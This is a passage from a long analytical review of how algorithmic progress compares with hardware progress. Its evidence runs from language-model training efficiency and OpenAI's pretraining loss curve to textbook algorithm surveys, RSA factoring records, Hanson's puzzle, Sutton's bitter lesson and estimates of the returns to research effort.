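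Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a 22,000-fold gain from algorithms, while training compute grew about a millionfold. On a log scale, algorithms account for 42% of the growth in effective compute. If compute had grown only at the rate of Moore's law, doubling every two years, their share would be 76%.

Ho and colleagues also calculated Shapley shares for pairs of models. The older models in their data are mostly recurrent neural networks (RNNs), which read text one token at a time and carry forward a summary of what came before. The LSTM is an RNN that keeps this summary for longer. The transformer, introduced in 2017, can use every earlier token directly and has since replaced RNNs, including LSTMs.

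| Earlier model | Later model | Algorithms | Larger models and more data |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNN (2012) | LSTM (2016) | 41% | 59% |
| RNN (2012) | Transformer (2018) | 33% | 67% |
| RNN (2012) | GPT-3 | 19% | 81% |
| LSTM (2016) | GPT-3 | 11% | 89% |
| Transformer (2018) | GPT-3 | 7% | 93% |

These shares are below 42% partly because Ho and colleagues calculated them from perplexity rather than its logarithm. Algorithms also have a smaller share in later pairs. The study found no clear slowdown in algorithmic progress after the transformer appeared, so the more likely reason for the smaller share is that developers began to increase compute much faster.

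The 22,000-fold figure is an extrapolation, and no pair of models in the data shows a gain that large. Developers improved their algorithms and enlarged their models at the same time, so the two effects are hard to separate. The method also does not separate the effect of using data better from the effect of having better data.

### Removing innovations one at a time

Gundlach and colleagues tested whether known innovations together account for the 22,000-fold efficiency gain. They trained small transformers, changed one component at a time, and measured how much more compute the altered version needed to reach the same loss. The components included the optimizer, how the model represents word order, and how it rescales numbers between layers. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and the schedule for adjusting parameters made almost no difference.

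The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the individual gains, including the one from switching from LSTMs, predicts a 21.7-fold gain, but making all the changes together produced only a 7.9-fold gain. The experiments left out three other improvements. Published estimates of their gains are twofold for mixture-of-experts models (which run only part of the network for each token), threefold for better data, and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Including them raises the total to about 76-fold, still 290 times too small.

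The team then trained models of different sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, to see whether the savings grew with scale. If C is training compute, the part of the loss above the floor shrank in proportion to:

- C^−0.067 for LSTMs
- C^−0.089 for transformers without the later improvements
- C^−0.093 for modern transformers

The two transformers improve at almost the same rate, so the later changes save a roughly constant factor. The LSTM improves more slowly, so it falls further behind as compute grows. It needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their estimate of a typical budget for a notable model in 2023:

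| Change | Saving at 2023 compute | Share of the gain, log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | 3,360-fold | 100% |

The second row is a correction to the scaling laws. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to spend most additional compute on larger models. With ten times the compute, their rule makes the model 5.4 times as large but uses only 1.9 times as much data. The Chinchilla researchers found that both should grow about equally, each roughly 3.2-fold. The old rule wastes little compute in small runs and more in large ones. However, nobody knows how many developers followed it, so the 3.7-fold saving may not have occurred in practice.

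The total of 3,360 is uncertain because it is extrapolated from very small models. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% in either direction, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860, a range that includes the 22,000 they set out to explain. Better-tuned LSTMs might also scale better than theirs. The finding that the two scale-dependent changes provided most of the gain was more robust in these checks than the size of the total.

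The 22,000-fold gain covers nine years and the 3,360-fold gain covers eleven, so the yearly rates of 2.7-fold and 2.1-fold are a fairer comparison.

The studies disagree more about the transformer. Ho and colleagues credited it with only a 7.2-fold reduction in the compute needed, or about a fifth of all algorithmic progress. Their formula allowed the transformer to reduce the loss by a fixed percentage but not to improve faster with scale, so its growing advantage would have appeared as general progress over time. They also tested formulas with changing exponents, which fitted the data almost as well. Their data therefore can't show whether researchers kept finding better algorithms or mostly benefited from using the transformer at larger scales.

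### Why users of the same algorithm see different rates

The exponents show how the transformer's advantage grows. To match a transformer without the later improvements, an LSTM needs compute proportional to:

C^(0.089 / 0.067) ≈ C^1.33

Dividing by the transformer's own compute, C, leaves C^0.33, so the saving grows with roughly the cube root of compute. With a thousand times as much compute, the saving is about ten times as large.

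Suppose three groups switch from LSTMs to transformers in the same year and never change their algorithms again. The third group increases its compute 4.1-fold a year, the trend for notable models.

| Growth in the group's compute | Growth in its measured saving over LSTMs |
|---|---|
| None | 0% a year |
| 2-fold a year | 26% a year |
| 4.1-fold a year | 60% a year |

Although the third group makes no discoveries after the switch, its rate is close to the 63% a year that Gundlach and colleagues measured relative to LSTMs.

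The gain also depends on the size of the training run. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all the innovations from 2012 to 2023 together reduced the compute needed about 20-fold, or 1.31-fold a year, for training runs of 10^16 operations. For runs with the compute typical of a notable model in 2023, the same innovations reduced it 2.1-fold a year.

The distortion is smaller when a company compares its algorithms with those of the year before. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which a company uses 10^25 operations for its 2025 model and 3 × 10^25 for its 2026 model. Its 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, so it reports a 3.3-fold gain. If it tried the new algorithms with the 2025 budget, it might find a gain of only 2.5-fold. Companies could measure this difference,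 but Davidson had to guess how they calculate their figures.

### What counts as algorithmic progress?

The studies also differ in what they include. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured the effects of better data and better models separately. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public training recipe and a public collection of text, then trained models using different combinations of recipe and text. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks rather than on loss, because loss depends on which texts a model has trained on. At 10^19 operations, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better models reduced it by a factor of 3.7. On a log scale, data accounts for two thirds of the combined gain.

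Data improved mainly because researchers learned to select it. The 2019 collection contained pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, developers were choosing pages from across the web, using programs trained to predict which texts would improve a model. Patel and Han caution that selection may matter less for large models, which can absorb more low-quality text. They also think better model designs were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, a benefit that Patel and Han's small runs could not measure.

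Byrnes (2026) argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that several similar-looking rates measure different things. Ho and colleagues found that training efficiency doubles about every eight months. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. A study of prices found that the efficiency of using models tripled each year. Byrnes thinks that, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, better learning algorithms have improved efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year.

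He suspects that Amodei's figure counts some gains twice. Suppose a company's chips run at 60% of their maximum speed. The company buys more chips, and the larger cluster is harder to coordinate, so the speed drops to 40% until engineers restore it to 60%. If the company calls this recovery a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain and also counts the full capacity of the new chips, it counts the same improvement twice. Gains of this kind are also limited, because chips can't exceed their maximum speed.

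Byrnes also tried to divide up the 600-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-2 between 2019 and 2026. He suggests factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for learning algorithms, 2.5 for code that uses the chips better, and 8 for data. On a log scale, hardware accounts for 28% of the fall and data for 33%. He chose the factors so that they would multiply to 600, so the breakdown is a plausibility check and not a measurement.

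*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. To remove the effect of shrinking profit margins, the researchers looked at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so sellers have little room to overcharge. They then divided the fall in price for these models by the fall in hardware prices, which left about threefold a year for algorithms. This is the residual method again, so the threefold figure includes anything else that made models cheaper to run.

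The rate also depends on the score. On a test of difficult science questions, prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of achieving a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year.

Byrnes attributes most of the threefold gain to distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. The small model costs less to run, but developers must first train the large one. A fall in the cost of using models therefore does not mean that the cost of training fell by the same factor.

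Post-training is even harder to include. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, was equivalent to using up to ten times the pretraining compute. Those models also use much more compute per answer, so part of that gain comes from the additional compute.

### Comparison with hardware

According to an Epoch AI figure that Byrnes uses, a dollar buys about 30% more computation each year. That is one doubling every 2.6 years, slower than the two-year doubling usually assumed for Moore's law. The last column shows how many times algorithmic efficiency doubles while hardware price-performance doubles once:

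| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year | Doublings per hardware doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Better models only, small runs | 1.2-fold | 0.8 |
| Byrnes | Learning algorithms since 2018, without the transformer and Chinchilla | 1.3-fold | 1.0 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | All innovations, 10^16 operations | 1.3-fold | 1.0 |
| Patel and Han | Better models and data, small runs | 1.9-fold | 2.4 |
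| Gundlach and colleagues | All innovations, 2023 compute | 2.1-fold | 2.8 |
| Ho and colleagues | Compute needed for a given loss | 2.7-fold | 3.8 |
| *The Price of Progress* | Cost of using a model | 3-fold | 4.2 |

The values in the first three rows are within Grace's range of 0.5 to 1, and the others are well above it. Part of the difference comes from hardware, which is improving more slowly than in most of the years Grace studied. If computation per dollar still doubled every eighteen months, Ho and colleagues' estimate would fall from 3.8 to 2.1 doublings.

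### The faster fall in loss since early 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki proposed using this measure to compare developers' progress and set shared safety limits. The test text is code from OpenAI's codebase that was kept out of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), Pachocki gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that produced major results in mathematics. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively, for the correct next token.

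*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, fits two straight lines to the results for OpenAI's models. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Under a scaling law, steady growth in effective compute would make the loss fall more slowly as it approached its floor. The faster fall therefore suggests that effective compute began growing much faster, unless the measurement changed or the newer models trained on more text like the test code.

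A rough calculation shows how large that increase might be. If E is the floor and α the scaling exponent, effective compute grows each year by a factor of:

e^(yearly fall in loss / (α × (L − E)))

OpenAI has not published E or α for its code. The table uses two invented values for the floor, E, and two values for the exponent, α, measured on ordinary text. The first exponent comes from Gundlach and colleagues and the second from the Chinchilla researchers. The table uses a loss of 0.91 for the earlier period and 0.80 for the later one.

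| Floor | Exponent | Growth per year, 2022–2025 | Growth per year since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.093 | 1.8-fold | 270-fold |
| 0.5 | 0.154 | 1.4-fold | 29-fold |
| 0.3 | 0.093 | 1.5-fold | 29-fold |
| 0.3 | 0.154 | 1.3-fold | 8-fold |

Over the long term, compute has grown 4.1-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 2.7-fold, or about 11-fold combined. This is within the range for 2026 but far above every figure for 2022 to 2025, so the earlier period may be the unusual one.

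gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an explanation that fits this pattern. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years. In early 2026 it solved the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and then used computing capacity that it had not been able to exploit before. On this account, the jump combines delayed algorithmic progress with delayed compute scaling, and researchers need not have begun finding new ideas seven times as fast.

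The measurements may also exaggerate the contrast. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the figures may not correct for this. If the new tokens were longer and harder to predict, the change would have hidden some of the progress in the slow period. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected the curve's shape was an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubted this, though OpenAI acknowledges its test set is small.

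Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of the faster fall is due to algorithms, because the company did not publish how much compute each model used. Raschka asked for the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. If OpenAI's compute grew tenfold a year in 2026, 29-fold growth in effective compute would leave a factor of 2.9 for algorithms and data. With the 8-fold figure, compute alone would more than explain the fall in loss.

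Pretraining loss also misses much of the recent progress. Mowshowitz points out that it barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although post-training made the later model far more capable. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve in response to OpenAI's and made the same point about gains from reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of post-training. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found that among open-weight reasoning models with equal pretraining loss, scores on a combined index of benchmarks still rose 52% as fast as the scores of the best open-weight models (95% interval 35 to 75%).

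## Are the problems that were measured typical?

The measured problems are probably not typical. People tend to keep records where progress is fast, easy to measure or worth advertising, so the domains with good records may have improved more than most. In the broadest check, a survey of 113 problems from computer science textbooks, almost half had little or no algorithmic progress. For inputs of a million items, the median problem gained about half as many doublings from algorithms as from hardware.

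### Grace's rule for ranking evidence

Grace warned in 2013 that people may write about an algorithm because it has improved unusually fast or slowly. She advised readers to consider an author's motives and to treat many estimates as optimistic. She trusted measurements more if they were planned before the results were known. She therefore ranked competitions above retrospective accounts, and problems that researchers chose early above those they chose after some progress.

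Earlier examples show why this ranking matters. Solvers improved far faster on Marques-Silva's hand-picked SAT instances than on those in the SAT Competition, and better algorithms sped up the solution of Grötschel's planning problem far more than that of Bixby's range of linear programs.

Competitions can also make progress look slower or faster than it is. Grace noted that the SAT organisers might reuse a problem because they expect it to stay difficult, which would make progress look too slow. But developers work hardest on what a contest measures, and it is easier to measure how well a program transcribes speech in one setting than to count the settings in which it works. Grace therefore expected well-defined measures to overstate the progress people care about.

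### A survey of textbook algorithms

In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021), Sherry and Thompson chose their problems from textbooks, without looking for fast progress. They used 57 textbooks covering 11 areas of computer science that leading universities teach, with one textbook per area for each decade since the 1960s, where one existed. They traced how the algorithms had improved using more than 1,137 research papers.

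The survey grouped algorithms that solve the same problem into families. Bubble sort and merge sort, for example, belong to the family for sorting a list by comparing its items. The survey included a family only if a textbook treated it as important and at least one research paper addressed it, which ruled out teaching exercises such as the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The 113 families had an average of eight algorithms each, but on average only 1.44 of these improved on the family's first algorithm by the survey's standard.

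That standard is the worst-case asymptotic running time, which describes how the number of steps grows with the size of the input, n. It keeps only the fastest-growing term and drops any constant in front, so an algorithm that takes 0.5(n² + n) steps counts as n². For a family whose best running time improved over t years, the yearly rate is:

(steps for the old algorithm / steps for the new algorithm)^(1/t) − 1

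Sherry and Thompson started the clock no earlier than 1940, so that algorithms from ancient Greece would not drag down the average. They compared the results with a standard benchmark of processor speed from 1978 to 2017. An earlier draft, *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, puts the hardware gain since 1978 at 50,000-fold, which is about 32% a year. The last column of the table uses that rate:

| Problem size, n | Families that outpaced hardware | Median improvement per year | Median family's doublings per hardware doubling |
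|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18% | 6% | 0.2 |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% | 0.5 |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% | 0.9 |

The families improved at very uneven rates. Just under half barely improved at any of these sizes, either because nobody worked on them, because the first algorithm was already the best possible, or because the problem remained too hard. Another 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year. The median family ranks just above the group that barely improved, so a different choice of textbooks could change the median rate considerably. However, all three medians were the same in the earlier draft, where the algorithms were sorted into 128 families.

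The rates above 1,000% need to be interpreted carefully, because the first algorithm in a family is often a brute-force method that nobody could use on a large problem. One family arranges a list so that the items people look up most often are the quickest to find. The obvious method takes exponential time. In 1971 Donald Knuth published one that takes n³ steps, and T. C. Hu and Alan Tucker published one that takes about n log n. For a million items, going from exponential time to n³ steps saved an enormous amount of computation, but nobody would ever have run the exponential method on a list that long.

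### Why the rate depends on problem size

Suppose the first algorithm in a family takes n² steps, and the best one forty years later takes n × log₂ n steps. Bubble sort and merge sort differ in this way.

| n | Steps, old | Steps, new | Saving | Rate over 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 million | 10,000 | 100-fold | 12% a year |
| 1 million | 1 trillion | 20 million | 50,000-fold | 31% a year |
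| 1 billion | 10^18 | 30 billion | 33-million-fold | 54% a year |

The same discovery yields much slower progress than hardware at the smallest problem size, about equal progress at a size of a million, and much faster progress at a billion. Faster processors speed up both algorithms by the same factor at every size. Sherry and Thompson found that the median algorithm family overtook hardware only at a problem size of about a trillion.

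They concluded that algorithms have probably mattered most in fields with large datasets, such as data analytics and machine learning. This inference is weak for machine learning because the survey covers only exact algorithms, which guarantee a correct answer. It therefore excludes programs that recognise images, predict text or play chess.

### What asymptotic analysis leaves out

Asymptotic analysis drops constants, which can make an algorithm look like an advance at sizes where it saves nothing. In the invented example used earlier, algorithm A takes n² steps and algorithm B takes 1,000n. At size 1,000 both take a million steps, but dropping the constant makes B appear to take only a thousand.

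To test whether constants had grown as algorithms improved, Sherry and Thompson reconstructed the full step counts, including constants, of the first and last algorithms in 65% of the families. The improvements were nearly the same as without constants, so constants had not generally grown. But they may have grown more in the remaining families, because complicated algorithms are more likely to have large constants and their steps are harder to count. Sherry and Thompson give the example of fast matrix multiplication, where some celebrated methods have such large constants that, as far as they knew, nobody had ever implemented them.

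AI has since added to such cases. In October 2026, *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) explained a new method that multiplies two N × N matrices in about N^(9/4) steps, compared with N³ for the schoolbook method. For matrices with a million entries each, this would count as a 178-fold saving in asymptotic analysis. But *What AI math is like* (vitalik.eth.limo, 2026) lists the method among recent AI discoveries and describes most of them as "galactic", meaning that their constants are too large for them to help at any practical size. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports a later proof by OpenAI that no method can have a lower exponent. If so, this family can never improve again by the survey's standard, although programmers could still make matrix multiplication faster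 in practice.

Worst-case analysis can also miss real progress. Sherry and Thompson count a change from one exponential algorithm to another as no improvement, because the worst case still takes too long to solve at the sizes they consider. Every SAT algorithm known in the period they studied takes exponential time in the worst case, so SAT solving would show no improvement. Yet better solvers greatly increased the number of real problems people could solve. The survey also excludes heuristics, approximate answers, savings in memory and better use of parallel processors. Some of the families that show no progress may therefore have improved a lot for their users.

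### Factoring

The RSA encryption system relies on the difficulty of factoring very large numbers into primes. In 1991 the company behind RSA published a list of numbers to factor and offered cash prizes. This is good evidence by Grace's rule because the company chose the numbers in advance. However, contestants could use as much computing time as they liked.

Grace found that the largest number factored had grown by about 5.5 digits a year, while the computing time spent on a record had risen about ten-thousand-fold since 1990. AI Impacts' *Progress in general purpose factoring* revised the growth to 6 digits a year between 1988 and 2009, and 4.5 digits a year between 1970 and 2017. The longer period ends with several years without a new record. The paper also estimated that computation per dollar had risen about 100,000-fold in two decades, so cheaper hardware could explain the whole increase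 in computing time.

A formula for how fast the work grows makes it possible to divide the progress roughly between hardware and algorithms, which Grace could not do. The best general method is the number field sieve, which collects pairs of numbers that split entirely into small primes and combines them to find the factors. Boudot, Gaudry and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing the Difficulty of Factorization and Discrete Logarithm*, give its running time for a number N as approximately:

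e^(1.92 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

The factoring record was 116 digits in 1990 and 232 digits in 2009. According to the formula, factoring the larger number takes 1.4 million times as much work. Computing time rose only about 10,000-fold, which leaves a factor of 140 for better algorithms, or 35% of the gain on a log scale. But the 1990 record used an older method, the quadratic sieve, whose running time grows faster, roughly as e^√(ln N × ln ln N). With that method, the work would have grown 240-million-fold, and the algorithms' share would be 52%. The ratio of algorithmic to hardware doublings was therefore between about 0.5 and 1.1, close to Grace's overall range.

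Boudot and colleagues warn that the sieve formula leaves out a term large enough to hide real speedups. The formula works tolerably for numbers of similar length. Hall (2026) reports in *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?* that Emmanuel Thomé, a member of their team, expected a 260-digit number to take about three times as much work as a 250-digit one, and the formula gives 2.6. It also predicts that the team's 240-digit record should have taken 2.2 times as much work as the 232-digit one, or about 4,400 years on a single processor core, but the team needed about 1,000. Part of this reduction came from newer processors, and the rest came from better-chosen settings and a known technique for testing many candidates at once that nobody had used before in a record for general numbers.

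Grace's trend did not last. In September 2026, Weis announced the factors of a 270-digit number in *RSA-896* (2026), found with the help of Anthropic's Claude. The record has therefore grown by about 2 digits a year since 2009. At Grace's rate of 5.5 digits a year, it would have reached about 325 digits. Factoring the new number takes only about 38 times as much work as factoring the one from 2009. If computation per dollar grew by 30% a year, cheaper hardware alone would have provided 86 times as much computation for the same money.

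This slowdown does not show that research on algorithms stopped. After the prize contest ended in 2007, fewer people may have been willing to pay for a record. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a site that tracks attacks on RSA, attributes the 2026 records to running the existing sieve on graphics processors. Meanwhile, AI agents at Google DeepMind found a cheaper way to factor some older keys, according to *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026).

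### Physics simulations

The physics figures are the weakest in Grace's survey. They come from a 2004 report, *A Science-Based Case for Large-Scale Simulation*, which aimed to win support for such simulations. Its graph shows software contributing about as much as hardware to the effective speed of magnetic fusion simulations. Grace found little explanation of the graph and thought the authors had probably selected examples that showed progress.

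The same report cites a more dramatic case, simulations of simple models of magnetic materials. Between 1970 and 1995, faster computers made these simulations a thousand times as fast, and better algorithms made them another ten million times as fast. Algorithms account for 70% of that gain on a log scale, and they doubled the speed about every 13 months. The case shows that progress this fast is possible, but not how common it is, because nobody knows how many less impressive simulations the report left out.

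Leaving out physics barely changes Grace's conclusion, because the planned SAT contests and the rough division of gains in the factoring records between algorithms and hardware support a similar range.

### How far to mark the figures down

How much to discount the figures depends on how they are used. Results from a contest or a large collection of test problems need little discount as a measure of progress in their own field. Striking single examples, such as Grötschel's planning problem or the magnetic models, need a large discount because they show what algorithms achieved once, not a typical rate.

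Grace's range of 50 to 100% of the hardware gain is too high as a default for a problem that nobody has measured. In Sherry and Thompson's survey, the median algorithm family's gain is below that range at a problem size of a thousand, at its lower end at a million, and well inside it only at a billion. There is also an almost even chance that better algorithms brought almost no gain, though the survey misses practical gains on problems like SAT.

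Grace argued that a sample can be useful without being representative. She reasoned that a trend that holds across many measured problems will probably hold for others, and that even an optimistic sample shows the high end of progress. The first argument looks weak because, in one survey, almost half of the families hardly improved. The second is better. The fastest measured progress, about one doubling a year, is a reasonable guide to the high end for problems that already have good methods. But progress can be faster on a problem that people still solve by brute force, because the first good algorithm for it can bring a gain of any size.

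## Why have algorithms and hardware often improved at similar rates?

The rates are less similar than they looked in 2013. Where they match, the most likely reason is that faster machines help people find better algorithms and make compute-intensive ones worth using. Nobody has measured how strong this effect is. If it is strong, algorithmic progress will slow when compute growth slows.

### Hanson's puzzle

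The economist Robin Hanson discussed an early draft of Grace's survey in *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms* (2013). Hardware had become about a million times cheaper in four decades, and algorithms seemed to have improved at a rate within a factor of two of hardware's. Yet the two kinds of work have little in common. Huge, tightly coordinated companies develop chips, while Hanson saw algorithms as the work of many small artisans who watch and copy one another. He concluded that the two rates of improvement probably share a cause.

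One possible explanation is that both technologies are digital, which makes them easier to reason about formally, but Hanson pointed out that many other digital technologies improve more slowly. Better software tools might speed up both kinds of work, or better algorithms might drive chip design, but neither explanation matched what he had heard from people in the two fields. He preferred the idea that there are always plenty of decent algorithms to try, but people need fast machines to explore them. He later added a variant, in which people already know the better algorithms but their machines are too slow to benefit from them.

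Two other explanations don't require a direct link between hardware and algorithms. Research effort may have grown in both fields, or the similar rates may come from the choice of problems and noise in the estimates.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Faster machines allow more experiments | Algorithmic progress slows when compute for research grows more slowly |
| Faster machines make known but costly methods worth using | New programs have little advantage on old machines |
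| Research effort grew in both fields | Algorithms improve fastest where research effort grows fastest |
| Selection and noise | The match weakens in fairer samples and better measurements |

### How close is the match?

"Within a factor of two" is a loose standard, which algorithms meet if they account for anything from a third to two thirds of a gain on a log scale. Hernandez and Brown noted that most of Grace's estimates took a lot of judgment, and her chess evidence was consistent with a hardware share of either 40% or 80%. In the textbook survey, which did not select for fast progress, almost half of the algorithm families hardly improved, while hardware sped up for all of them. Selection for fast progress therefore explains part of the similarity in rates. It does not explain the even split between algorithms and hardware in the SAT time-leap experiment, which measured both contributions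 directly, although that single result could be a coincidence.

In the same experiment, the best new solver finished more than twice as many problems as the best old one, even on the 1999 computer. This suggests that progress in solvers did not depend mostly on faster machines, since much of the improvement would have worked in 1999 if anyone had known how to write it. Language models are different, because the transformer's advantage grows with compute. Ho and colleagues also cite Robert Bixby's account of how more computing power let programmers implement more advanced algorithms for linear programming.

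Developers might still have needed fast machines to discover methods that run well on slow ones. *Modeling Progress in AI* (Brundage, 2015) notes that hardware and software interact in this way, among others, because faster hardware lets researchers run more experiments, and a wider range of them, in the same time.

Hanson proposed a test. The speed of sequential computation was levelling off while parallel computation kept growing, so progress in sequential algorithms should slow down and progress in parallel ones should not. Sequential SAT solvers did gain more between 2003 and 2008 than in the following 13 years, measured by how many problems from the 2022 competition they could solve. But processor speeds had fallen below their trend by 2004, before most of the fast progress. The test is also weakened because parallel computation can help improve sequential algorithms, since a developer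 can try out a sequential solver on hundreds of processors at once.

### Computing power in five fields

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, looked for the effect of compute in two games and three industries. For each, they fitted a straight line relating performance to the logarithm of computing power:

| Field | Observations | Gain with ten times the compute | Variation explained | Growth in compute per year |
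|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 Elo | 88% | 38% |
| Go, since 1990 | 104 | 246 Elo | 49% | 95% |
| US temperature forecasts | 18 to 22 | About 0.3 °F less error | 73–94% | 51% |
| Protein folding | 5 | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 145% |
| BP's offshore oil exploration | 33 | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% | 70% |

Some of these results rest on little data. Thompson and colleagues went through about 200 papers on protein folding but could extract the compute for only five programs. They had planned to study four oil companies but dropped three because of sparse or implausible records. They also calculated the figure for BP after removing a downward trend, which arose because the easiest wells were drilled first.

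Compute explains half or more of the variation in almost every row, but algorithms may have contributed more than the rest. Suppose that compute and algorithmic efficiency both double every year, and that each doubling adds 50 Elo. Ratings then rise by 100 points a year. In a regression on compute alone, each doubling of compute would appear to add all 100 points, and compute would explain all of the variation, even though algorithms produced half of the gain. The real data have this problem too. In weather forecasting, the calendar year alone explains 98% of the variation in the logarithm of compute, so the regression can't separate the effect of compute from that of anything else that grew steadily.

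The chess result suggests this matters. A gain of 242 Elo for ten times the compute is 73 Elo per doubling of compute, about twice what the 1990s engine Rebel gained per doubling when Hippke moved it to a modern machine. But weaker programs gain more from speed, so part of the difference may be real.

Thompson and colleagues also compared changes from one observation to the next, which removes the shared trend. The chess estimate fell to 93 Elo, with a standard error of 55, and explained only 3% of the variation. The Go result was stronger, at 209 Elo and 24% of the variation. Among the weather forecasts, only the three-day forecast still showed a clear effect. This is a strict test, because programmers may need years to exploit a new machine.

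The main evidence for causation comes from outside the regressions. For example, the US weather agency lets a forecast that must finish in one hour run for two, to see whether a computer twice as fast would improve it. Such tests show that compute helps, but not how much of the historical trend it caused. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that their figure for compute implicitly includes "the algorithm changes needed to harness it".

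Oil exploration shows how gains from algorithms and hardware become hard to separate. Seismic modelling maps underground rock from reflected waves. An early paper on solving the wave equations described the full calculation as computationally prohibitive, and companies mapped the rock in two-dimensional slices instead. Three-dimensional modelling had become possible by 1982. About 70% of wells succeed with it, compared with 30 to 35% without it. A regression would attribute this improvement to compute, but the companies needed both faster computers and the new method.

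### The bitter lesson

The AI researcher Richard Sutton argues that hardware matters more than dividing progress between hardware and algorithms suggests. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he wrote that over 70 years the most effective methods had been general ones that make use of more computation, ultimately because computation kept getting cheaper. In his account, researchers tend to treat the available compute as fixed and improve a program by building in what they know about the task. This helps at first but reaches a plateau. In slightly more time than a typical project takes, machines become so much faster that a simpler method overtakes the program.

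In chess, programs that searched deeply beat programs built on human understanding of the game, and in Go, programs that combined search with learning from self-play did the same. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that encoded knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. In vision, learned networks such as AlexNet, which used graphics processors, replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and other features.

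The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within days in *A Better Lesson*. He granted that Sutton had many good examples but objected, according to *The Wrong Classroom* (2019), that search and learning succeeded only because people designed them well. KDnuggets' *Compute Goes Brrr* (2020) gives the example of convolutional layers, a human design that modern image classifiers would be hard to imagine without.

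Both sides can be right, because one question is how much algorithms contributed and the other is when the gains came. Search and learning are algorithms, and a 1970s speech program would still rely on its hand-written rules if it ran on a modern computer, so the new methods deserve a large share of the credit. Sutton argues that methods like these win when computers become fast enough. If so, hardware determines how fast algorithms improve even where algorithms account for half of the improvement, which would explain the coincidence Hanson noted. But Sutton chose his examples to make a point, and they do not show how often hardware held a method back.

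### What more research effort buys

If growing research effort explains the match, algorithms should improve faster in fields where effort grows faster. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, used a standard formula from growth economics:

growth rate of A = θ × I^λ / A^β

Here A is the efficiency of algorithms, I is research input and θ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra research speeds up progress, and β measures how quickly further progress gets harder. Their ratio, r = λ/β, is the return to research effort. If research input grows steadily, each doubling of it eventually brings r doublings of efficiency.

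| Field | Measure of research input | Return, r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | Tests of proposed changes | 0.8 | about 0.6 to 1.1 |
| Linear programming | Authors of papers | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |
| Computer vision | Authors of papers | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | Authors of papers | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| SAT solving | Authors of papers | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |

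The interval for chess is calculated from a standard error of 0.15. The other intervals are wide because each uses a single figure for the whole period's progress. The SAT figure can't help explain why algorithms and hardware improved at similar rates, because it assumes that they did. Erdil and colleagues took the finding that algorithms mattered at least as much as hardware and assigned algorithms the two-year doubling time of Moore's law.

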